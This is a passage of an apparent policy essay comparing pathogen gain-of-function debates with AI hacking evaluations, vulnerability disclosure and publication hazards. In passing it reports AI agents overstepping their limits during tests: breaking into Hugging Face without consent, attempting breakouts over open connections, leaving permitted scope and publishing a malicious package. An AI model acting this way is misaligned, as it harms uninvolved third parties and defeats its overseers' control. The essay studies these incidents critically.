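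Fouchier also multiplied the effects of the safety measures as if each worked independently of the others. Suppose that one infected worker in a hundred goes unnoticed. That worker gets neither drugs nor quarantine, so the two measures together can reduce the risk of spread by a factor of at most about 100, however well they work for the other 99. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three CDC accidents in which staff took dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. Precautions in the first laboratory couldn't protect people in the next one. Anthropic made a similar mistake when its tests ran on an open internet connection that it believed was closed. OpenAI's plan for two independent layers of network control would therefore offer less protection if the same mistake could defeat both.

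Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also uncertain. They admit that the better laboratories may be safer than their figures imply and that an altered virus might kill fewer than 1 percent of those infected. But even if the true risk were a thousand times lower than their lowest estimate, the expected toll would still be two deaths per laboratory-year. Their case for caution holds under much larger errors than Fouchier's case for calling the risk negligible.

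AI labs could have this argument with better information, because they have far more records than the virologists, who had four infections. If labs published how many of their runs had an open connection and how many breakout attempts occurred in those runs, outsiders could estimate the accident rate directly. The harm per accident would still be hard to estimate, as it was for the flu.

### Does elicitation create an ability or reveal one?

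The main reason to doubt the analogy is that the two teams created ferret-transmissible viruses that did not exist before, while most hacking tests leave a finished model's weights unchanged.

The pathogen rules treat creating a dangerous virus differently from observing one. Under the 2017 guidance, a virus recovered from nature doesn't count as enhanced, however dangerous it is. The advisory board also expected that studies of how circulating viruses behave would not normally need extra review. Running a finished model on a cyber range, even with its refusals removed, is closer to these studies than to the ferret experiments.

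Further training to hack is different because the 2017 definition depends on what the research is expected to generate, and by that standard a lab that trains a model into a better attacker is creating something. But nobody knows beforehand whether the training will work, and OpenAI's training of gpt-oss achieved very little. Virologists raised the same objection to the words "reasonably anticipated", saying they would not need to do an experiment if they could predict its result. Epstein replies that a rule for deciding whether to run an experiment has to be applied before the outcome is known. The test in the 2024 policy was whether experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and this wording would suit training runs equally well.

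Scaffolds are harder to classify. AgentFlow, the program that automatically searches for better scaffolds, found ten zero-days without changing the model. It makes more sense to say that a powerful purpose-built scaffold creates a capability than that it reveals what the model could already do, because an attacker uses the whole system, including the new scaffold, and not just the weights.

Some supporters of the ferret experiments said the most valuable result was proof that a few mutations could make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. The teams created a virus to show this, and the finding could interest attackers as well as health officials. Attackers can likewise learn what is possible from a hacking test, even if the test gives the model no new ability.

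If labs create a dangerous hacking ability, they mostly do so in ordinary training, before elicitation, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A ban on elicitation would not stop that training, and it would prevent the lab from finding out what ability the model had gained. In virology, by contrast, a ban on the experiment also prevents the pathogen from being made, unless nature or another laboratory makes it.

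### Applying the term to AI

Writers on AI have borrowed the term, though not always with the same meaning. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum post, uses it for giving AI systems abilities that "no sane person wants" them to have, such as knowing whether they are deployed in the real world. The post leaves open whether people should do such work. It raises the question of how researchers could test a method for detecting dangerous abilities if nobody is allowed to build a system that has them.

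One reply suggests a narrower meaning of "gain of function". In biology, the worry is about particular functions, such as transmissibility, and a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin is not a concern. The AI equivalent would be a list of dangerous functions. The reply's example is training Gato, a general-purpose DeepMind model, to find zero-days. Under this definition, the term fits OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss but not AISI's tests of finished models. Another reply objects that all technology is "gain-of-function research on matter", so the only useful question is how dangerous the gained function is.

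There is a good case that the term "gain-of-function" is misleading, even in biology. Lipsitch and Inglesby warned in 2014 that it was too broad, because it also describes techniques that have nothing to do with pandemics. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the head of NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other in a Senate hearing about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Epstein traces the quarrel to their different definitions. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review. Officials avoided the phrase in the 2017 and 2024 policies, but the 2025 order revived it with the word "dangerous" in front.

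The term "gain-of-function" blurs the difference between testing an AI model and training it to attack. It also suggests a pandemic-scale catastrophe before anyone has shown that one is possible. People who object to training models for attack would do better to state that objection directly than to use the term.

### Copying, theft and escape

A virus copies itself, so a single infected worker could start a pandemic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and did not spread this way, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. A frontier model is also a large file that needs expensive hardware, which makes it harder to steal and use than a vial of virus.

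Some products of a test are easy to copy, however. A working exploit and a good prompt are both short pieces of text. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached outside systems because they installed it automatically. A model could also write a program that spreads by itself and runs without the model's weights or the hardware needed to run them. Software owners have an advantage over doctors because a patch can remove the flaw completely, but many owners are slow to install one.

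The risk of theft is more similar in the two fields. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted risk assessments to cover an insider who steals a strain and a stranger who recreates it from a published paper. An AI lab faces both dangers, because a thief could take an unguarded copy of the model and a reader could reconstruct a method from a detailed report.

So far, the two fields have opposite accident records. Fouchier reported no laboratory infections in a decade of flu transmission studies, but a single infection could have killed millions. Outsiders have repeatedly lost credentials, private data and time to hacking tests. Regulators of rare catastrophes have to rely on estimates, whereas an AI lab can learn from frequent small accidents if it records them honestly, though it can learn little from them about how bad the worst one could be.

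### Safer ways to answer the same question

Critics of the ferret experiments asked what other research could have produced the same knowledge. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) applied a test from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of ethics for research on humans. The Code permits an experiment that endangers life only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method can achieve them. They argued that safer work would do more for surveillance and vaccine design. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the debate, describes their approach as judging a risky study by its marginal benefit, which is what the study adds to the results of safer ones.

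Supporters of the experiments answer that viruses mutate constantly, and scientists who know which mutations matter can prepare vaccines in advance. Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that this had worked. They pointed out that a mutation that is dangerous in one strain can be harmless in another, and they saw no sign that the ferret results had affected governments' preparations for H5N1, which some countries had already begun.

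Fouchier's defence made this problem worse. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in humans, although he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the experiments are less dangerous, but their results are also less useful. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, one altered strain in four is dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were, which is still high, and health officials who rely on the results respond to the wrong strain three times out of four. Making a hacking test less realistic similarly makes it safer but less informative.

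Elicitation does better than the ferret experiments on usefulness, because its results have changed decisions, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. But the safer-alternatives test applies to each method separately, and some methods fail it:

- To learn whether a model can take over a company network, testers can use a sealed range. A live internet connection adds realism but is seldom necessary.
- To learn whether a model can build exploits, testers can often use recent flaws that software makers have already patched. Only a search for unknown flaws shows whether the model can find them, and testers can run it on a copy of the software in isolation.
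- To learn whether a model leaves its permitted scope, testers can build a simulated task with no solution, as Anthropic did after its incidents.
- To learn what a thief could do with retrained weights, testers may have to retrain the model. They could first try the method on an older model, which would be less dangerous if someone stole it.

The 2017 criterion ruled out an experiment only if a safer alternative was "equally efficacious". A sealed hacking test is usually slightly less realistic than an open one, so a lab could truthfully say that the sealed test wasn't equally efficacious and connect the model to the internet anyway. A criterion based on marginal benefit closes this loophole, because the lab would have to show that the extra realism is worth the extra risk. After July 2026, it could seldom show this.

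### Whether others will get there anyway

Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and Fouchier argued that the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. He is probably right, but that doesn't show that nature would ever produce the particular strain in his laboratory. The "No Blue Sky" principle is meant to address this gap in his argument.

In AI, rivals are almost certain to develop the same ability soon. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 took about three months to catch up with April's second-best model. A lab therefore can't keep the ability out of the world for long by declining to test its model. A leaked result would also do limited harm, because it would only give attackers the ability some months early. Those months still matter, because defenders need them to install patches.

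A version of the "No Blue Sky" principle would suit the most aggressive forms of elicitation. A lab would train a model to be a better attacker only if it could name a credible adversary who might soon build the same thing. This rule would usually permit attack training on a model with downloadable weights, but not on one that stays on the lab's servers, unless there was a serious risk of theft.

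Pathogen reviews also move too slowly for AI. The new board has 90 days for each project, which is roughly how long Kimi K3 took to catch up. A review of that length would use up most of the warning that a test is supposed to provide. Even the policy's 30-day procedure for emergencies and national security is longer than the gap of about two weeks between OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and AISI's published result on Zero Energy.

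### Rules that follow public money

Every US policy on enhanced pathogens has relied mainly on conditions attached to federal funding. CRS cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where these conditions may not apply. The 2026 policy is meant to narrow this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences funding to report dangerous work they do with private money. Institutions without that federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, with a warning that refusal may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts.

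A funding condition like the one for gain-of-function research would miss most of what matters in AI, because frontier labs pay for their own tests. They also had no general duty to disclose the results. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) told Congress in December that AI companies could report their safety tests to CAISI voluntarily but that no federal law required it. The threat of losing government contracts might have more influence, but only on labs that want to sell to the government.

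A rule that binds private firms needs a statute. Epstein notes that one may already exist for pathogens. The law on "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins, applies no matter who funds the work, and the government could add enhanced pathogens to the list. But it would have to define them by how virulent and transmissible they are, and a court might find that definition too vague for researchers to know what the law forbids. A statute on hacking tests would have the same problem, since the labs haven't settled what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. The conditions of a test would be easier to define, such as whether the model can reach the internet, whether its safeguards are off, and whether the lab is training it to attack.

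## What to do with the software flaws that tests uncover

Even a sealed test can uncover a zero-day in software that thousands of companies run. Those companies don't know about the flaw, so the tester has to decide whom to tell and when.

### Where the flaws come from

The number of new flaws a test uncovers depends on what the model attacks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known flaws, so the software's maker normally learns nothing new from a success. Exceptions include the two zero-days that GPT-6 Astra used in OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench. But when a test uses up-to-date software with no planted flaws, almost any success uncovers a new flaw.

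Irregular's *FrontierCyber* is a test of this kind. The model gets a real phone, router, database or web service with its usual defences running, and an objective such as reading the phone's contacts, but isn't told where to look. Every run starts from the same configuration so that Irregular can compare models. A hidden flag confirms success, but even a failed run can expose a flaw. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are present. If a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past the browser's limits. In one phone task, a model combined several flaws into a new attack that reached private information. Irregular is now reporting its first findings to the companies concerned.

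Once a reported flaw becomes public, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, and the task can no longer measure whether they can find it themselves. This gives testers some reason not to report a good find, which is one argument for binding rules on when to report.

### Three ways to report a flaw

Security researchers have disagreed for decades about what someone who finds a flaw should do with it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can protect themselves only if they know too, and that publicity forces the maker to act. The drawback is that attackers who didn't know about the flaw also learn of it before a patch exists.

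Under private reporting, the finder tells only the software's maker about a flaw, and the maker chooses when to publish it. This protects users if nobody else finds the flaw, but the maker has little reason to hurry. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for zero-days, says its researchers had reported flaws privately for over a decade before they set deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

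The compromise is coordinated disclosure with a deadline, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and promises to publish it on a fixed date, whether or not a patch is ready. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45 days. When the centre adopted this limit in 2000, Alan Paller, a security trainer, told *Government Technology* that waiting helped the attackers, because "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

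Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2015 it began allowing 14 extra days for makers who were about to release a fix. In 2020, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*, it tried waiting the full 90 days even when a fix came early, to encourage thorough patches and give users time to install them. Since 2021 it has published the details 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced another trial, in which the team publicly names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details.

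The deadlines seem to work. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5 percent of the flaws in time, and Project Zero had published only 95 without a patch. Project Zero argues that publishing these did little harm, because a typical report covers one link in a chain of exploits, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could have found another flaw. That argument was more convincing when building an exploit took rare skill. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit within minutes.

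Anthropic is about to shorten its disclosure deadlines under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, while OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline.

| Organisation | When it publishes | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, patched or not | Sooner or later in unusual cases, such as active attacks |
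| Google Project Zero | After 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | 14 more days if a fix is imminent; 7 days in total if attackers are using the flaw |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | After 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch | Case by case |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | After 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or once a patch is out; full technical details generally 30 days after the patch | 14 more days if the maker is making progress; 7 days in total if attackers are using the flaw |
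| OpenAI | Usually when the maker agrees | Active attacks, or a maker who doesn't respond or act |

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library, to secure their connections. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials with which a browser checks that a bank's website really belongs to the bank. The model also built a working exploit. Anthropic's usual process for such a flaw has six steps:

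1. The model reports a candidate flaw, and Anthropic adds it to a list.
2. An outside security firm reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. If no fix exists yet, the firm writes a report for the maintainers, the people who look after the software.
3. Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding, a kind of fingerprint computed from its details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but anyone can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed the details.
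4. The maintainers receive the report, write a fix and release it.
5. The flaw gets a public catalogue number, in this case CVE-2026-5194, and Anthropic holds back the full technical details for a while.
6. Users install the fix.

The wolfSSL flaw had a patch by 22 May 2026. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, but users can remain vulnerable until the fix reaches their devices. Manufacturers build libraries like wolfSSL into their products, so each one has to add the new version to its software and get the update onto its customers' devices.

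### Findings by the thousand

This process works well for a single flaw, but Project Glasswing uncovers far more. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations that run important software access to Mythos Preview. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

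Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and keeps a public count of the results. Anthropic gave these figures on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. It says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and it has many confirmed ones that it hasn't yet passed on.

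Repair is slower still. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* cites May figures showing that maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 reported flaws, or about 6 percent. By November the share had doubled to 12 percent, but the number still unpatched had roughly tripled, from 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, new reports outnumbered new patches by more than six to one. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches, and some reports are mistaken or too trivial to fix.

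The quality of the findings is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers may decline to fix. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records. It suggests that maintainers spend much of their time on reports that are less urgent than they look.

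Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and before Glasswing they already faced a flood of poor AI-written reports from people hoping for a reward. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), curl stopped paying for reports for this reason. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and its new policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. But a slower pace leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had evidently found them first.

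Companies that search their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning software, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Labs would therefore probably do more good by paying for repairs and giving maintainers better tools than by sending them more findings. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company intends to move its support in that direction.

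### How long to keep a flaw secret

Secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) doubts this protection will last when an AI tool found the flaw, since an attacker can run the same tool. Keeping a report secret also takes work that can delay the patch. In the same discussion, Jeremy Stanley was tempted to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret.

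Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance each week of finding a particular flaw. Over the 13 weeks of a 90-day deadline, their chance of finding it is 1 − 0.99^13, or about 12 percent. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 5 percent, the 13-week chance rises to about 49 percent. A patch after four weeks would reduce that to about 19 percent.

These invented numbers show why Anthropic wants shorter deadlines. But a shorter deadline reduces the risk only if the patch also comes sooner. Otherwise the finder publishes an unpatched flaw, and attackers can learn of it. Project Zero could rely on its deadline because software makers nearly always met it. If Anthropic strictly applied a 30-day deadline at the current rate of repair, it would publish thousands of unpatched flaws. So far it has not been strict. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still undisclosed after Anthropic's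 90-day deadline. The new policy allows exceptions, and Anthropic will probably need many, because it sets deadlines by the severity of the flaw and not by the resources of whoever has to fix it. A month is reasonable for a large software company but often too short for two volunteers with fifty reports.

Project Zero treats a public change to source code as equivalent to disclosure, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. AI makes such changes easier to study. Anthropic's practice of holding back technical details after a patch therefore mainly hinders unskilled attackers, and users who delay installing the patch are exposed from the day it is released. Even users who update immediately may be too late, as Cybersecurity Dive cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived seven days after exploits on average.

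Hurrying a patch is also risky. Project Zero recalls several cases in which a first patch was incomplete or introduced another flaw. Shorter deadlines leave maintainers less time to test their fixes, and users who follow the NCSC's advice to install patches within hours have little time to notice a bad one. Anthropic sends a suggested patch with its report where it can, which saves the maintainer some work, but someone still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything.

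### A national clearinghouse

If several labs scan the same software, its maintainers may receive the same flaw report several times. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to work with other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm findings and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking reports.

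Reports enter the clearinghouse through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon. Software analyses and ranks them, then passes them to CERT/CC, whose staff may coordinate disclosure with the makers of the affected products. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, thinks a clearinghouse could be valuable if it removed false and duplicate reports before maintainers saw them. She doubts that this one has enough staff, and expects that reports could wait for weeks or months. The clearinghouse also can't coordinate researchers who don't take part, and most people will keep reporting directly to the maker.

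Her most serious objection is that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, who could get from one break-in what they would otherwise have to steal from a thousand projects. The same is true of Anthropic's list of candidate flaws, so a lab that hunts for flaws on this scale already runs much of the risk.

Other critics question who should run the clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and that the government should restore that agency's lost staff instead. The Treasury's involvement makes some sense, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But the critics seem right that software makers and researchers are more likely to trust CERT/CC and CISA, which have worked with them for years. The clearinghouse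 would be most useful for flaws that affect many organisations at once, when somebody has to tell hospitals and water companies what to do, though it won't write the missing patches.

### Flaws a government would rather keep

A government may prefer that nobody repairs a flaw. Intelligence agencies use zero-days to enter foreign networks, and they can lose that access when the maker issues a patch. Through its vulnerabilities equities process, the US government weighs that access against the safety of everyone else who uses the software. The White House published the rules for this process in 2017.

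An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). The other agencies say whether they want to disclose it or keep it secret, and if they can't agree, a board drawn from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments decides. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and how useful it is for intelligence or police work. Each year the board reconsiders the flaws that the government has kept secret. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can limit what the government discloses.

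The best-known example of the risk of keeping flaws secret is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had used for years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a patch. In May the WannaCry worm used it to spread to computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. If an agency found it with a model that others can buy, or will be able to download in a few months, somebody else will probably find it too. Defenders of secrecy could argue that repairing one flaw among thousands makes users only slightly safer, but in that case the agency also loses little by disclosing it, because it can find another.

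The June order doesn't mention the equities process. It gives the clearinghouse the job of getting flaws repaired, but it also gives a part in setting it up to the NSA, which has reasons to want some flaws left open. Researchers would have more reason to trust Gold Eagle if it publicly promised to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker. Britain has a similar problem. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, runs its own equities process and is the parent of the NCSC, which reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy range.

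A lab can avoid most of this problem by telling the maker first. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with anyone else before publication, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. OpenAI's looser policy allows it, in some circumstances, to tell government bodies "in addition to, or instead of" the maker, even if the maker hasn't consented to wider disclosure. Telling a government body instead of the maker is hard to defend unless the maker can't be reached or refuses to act, since it could leave the flaw known only to OpenAI and an agency that could exploit it.

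### Whether the finder was entitled to look

Disclosure rules cover how to report a flaw and mostly assume that the finder was allowed to look for it. Anthropic's policy touches on this by covering only open-source software and whatever closed-source software the company has permission to study. OpenAI's policy also covers commercial software and doesn't make permission a condition.

Permission seldom matters much when testers work on a copy of a program on their own machine, because the test affects nobody else. But it does matter when they enter someone else's running system, and a careful report afterwards doesn't make up for the intrusion. OpenAI's agents found real weaknesses at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had not agreed to a test and had to investigate the break-in as a crime.

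Even when a tester is entitled to look for flaws, finding one does no good until somebody repairs it. By November, at least 28,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws had gone to neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer. A thief who copied the list would not have to search for the flaws, so each unreported finding adds to the damage an accident or theft could do. This is true even though Anthropic did not create the flaws and attackers might have found some of them anyway.

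The backlog of unpatched flaws matters less for elicitation, because a lab that only wants to measure a model needs far fewer flaws. FrontierCyber can distinguish between models with a fixed set of tasks, and its testers can report what they find at a pace that software makers can manage. Glasswing is mainly a repair programme, so it should be judged by how many flaws get patched. Its patches don't justify every hacking test, and the backlog is a weak reason to oppose tests that add little to it. For measurement, a sensible rule would be to search for new flaws only as fast as the lab can confirm and report them.

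### Warning defenders about an ability

Reporting a flaw helps the software's maker repair one product. But if a test shows that a model can cheaply break into a whole class of systems, everyone who runs such a system is at risk, and no patch will remove the model's ability. Whether a lab must warn those operators is less settled.

A lab arguably has a duty to warn people about the flaws its tests uncover, because it knows about the danger, may soon add to it by releasing the model, and can warn them with little effort. Through Glasswing, Anthropic warned selected defenders by giving them the model before the public could use it. But the programme included only about 50 organisations, a small part of those at risk. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic allowed its partners to share their findings more widely, after pressure that included a letter from Congressman Josh Gottheimer. He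 argued that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. That seems right, especially when the warnings would reach small organisations, which can't expect an invitation to a programme like Glasswing.

A warning can also inform attackers, but a lab could limit what they learn. Under Project Zero's 2025 trial, the team names the affected product but withholds the details. It argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that one more exists. A lab could likewise state what kind of system its model can break into, how long that takes and what it costs, without describing any flaw. Attackers would still learn that such an attack is possible, but they would need a comparable model to carry it out.

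Another objection is that these warnings are advertising. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust its figures without releasing the details. A lab that sells security products gains from alarming its customers. This incentive is a reason not to withhold the warning but to have someone independent confirm it, as AISI did for OpenAI's Astra models.

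A lab should warn defenders as soon as it has good evidence that its model has offensive hacking ability. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the fixes, so a warning on the day of release comes too late for most defenders. A lab that decides not to release its model should still warn them, because a rival may have the same ability within months.

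## What to publish about hacking tests

A lab that warns defenders about its model's hacking ability could also publish the tasks it set, the method it used to draw out that ability, a record of every run, and any working exploits. Other researchers need some of this material to check the result, but attackers could use some of it to break into computers.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he describes apply to hacking tests.

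A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The equivalent in hacking is a working exploit, which someone can run without understanding it.

An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, since a capable developer could work out the rest. Sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to make others attempt it. AISI's Zero Energy result spread one such idea, that a model can break into a carefully defended network.

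A report creates an attention hazard when it highlights a powerful possibility that people already know about. Attackers can choose from many ways of doing harm, and singling out a promising one saves them the work of finding it. By December 2026 it was common knowledge that models could hack, but the news that a successful run cost $168 could still persuade a criminal to try.

Bostrom catalogues these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so identifying one isn't by itself a reason for secrecy. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A lab would have a similar problem if it published scores for every model except the newest, because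 readers would guess that the missing score was high.

### Five products of a test

The products of a test differ in what they offer an attacker and in who else has a use for them.

| Product | Main hazard | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Idea and attention | Defenders, governments and customers |
| Task set | Data, if the flaws in it are unpatched | Researchers who want to repeat the test or try another model |
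| Elicitation method | Idea, and data if it includes a scaffold's code | Testers who want to avoid under-elicitation |
| Transcript | Data | Anyone checking for cheating or mistakes |
| Exploit | Data | The software's maker, and few others |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the Zero Energy score on 1 December 2026, together with the time and cost of the runs. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI publishes test results to promote a shared understanding of AI among governments, industry and the public. A more detailed score can be more useful without being more dangerous. For example, Irregular reported GPT-6 Astra's results by difficulty. The model's success rate on easy challenges was 63 percent, up from its predecessor's 14 percent, a much bigger gain than on hard ones. Defenders learn from this breakdown that weakly protected systems are most at risk, and it gives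 attackers no information about how to get into them.

Published task sets usually include only flaws that already have a patch. *ExploitGym* (2026), the source of the tasks OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, follows this rule so that its collection poses no immediate risk to software users. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) does the same, and adds that researchers need transparent evaluation to develop safeguards. Publication still poses some risk to users who haven't installed the patches, and later models may train on the published answers. But outsiders who can examine the tasks may notice faults, such as tasks with no solution.

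Elicitation methods are harder to judge. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) compares ways of organising hacking agents on 20 deliberately vulnerable targets. The paper says that any release of such agents creates a risk of misuse, and it calls for strict control over access. It justifies the work on the grounds that it lets people test agents on local targets and doesn't encourage opaque testing against uninvolved third parties. That is a good reason to publish the targets but a weaker one to publish the agent designs, because a better design also works against systems whose owners never agreed to a test.

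*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) covers attacks on flaws that were not yet public. To reduce misuse and premature disclosure, the researchers withheld the attack transcripts, the targets, the exploit instructions and even the patches. They published anonymised outcomes and enough aggregate data for others to reproduce the analysis. This seems right for flaws that are still secret, but it prevents readers from checking whether a model cheated, because testers discover cheating in the transcripts and a table of outcomes doesn't show it.

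The decision about exploits is the easiest. Researchers found 23 previously unreported flaws while building and running *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on mobile apps. They released the test software, 13 app environments and the 495 probes that score an agent's attacks. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, which would have given attackers working exploits against those versions of the apps. Other researchers can still run the whole test on a new model, so withholding the exploits hardly limits their work.

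In each case the researchers judged their own work, and researchers gain from publishing. Their decisions are still fairly consistent, though the one about methods is the least clear.

### When publication helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on software security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether either side's comparison was justified.

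They argue that publishing knowledge helps an attacker only if he would not otherwise have obtained it and can use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain under the same conditions, but only if an effective defence also exists and is easy to spread.

Software flaws meet both conditions well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well learn of one even if nobody publishes it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and most buildings stayed vulnerable because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

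Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research often resembled the locks. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

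Hacking tests produce both kinds of knowledge. An exploit depends on one flaw and stops working against anyone who installs the patch. Patching that flaw doesn't make an elicitation method useless, because a good scaffold can find the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning therefore supports publishing tasks and exploits after a patch, but gives less support to publishing methods. Still, the case for openness is stronger for hacking than for voice imitation, because the targets are computers, which their owners can protect, and defenders can use the same scaffold to search their own software.

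Two of the assumptions about software now look too favourable. Patches no longer reliably arrive within weeks, given the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported. The Goldilocks zone has probably widened too, because attackers can use models to interpret technical papers they can't follow themselves. Both changes strengthen the case for withholding technical details. But AI also makes independent discovery more likely, so withholding them protects users for a shorter time.

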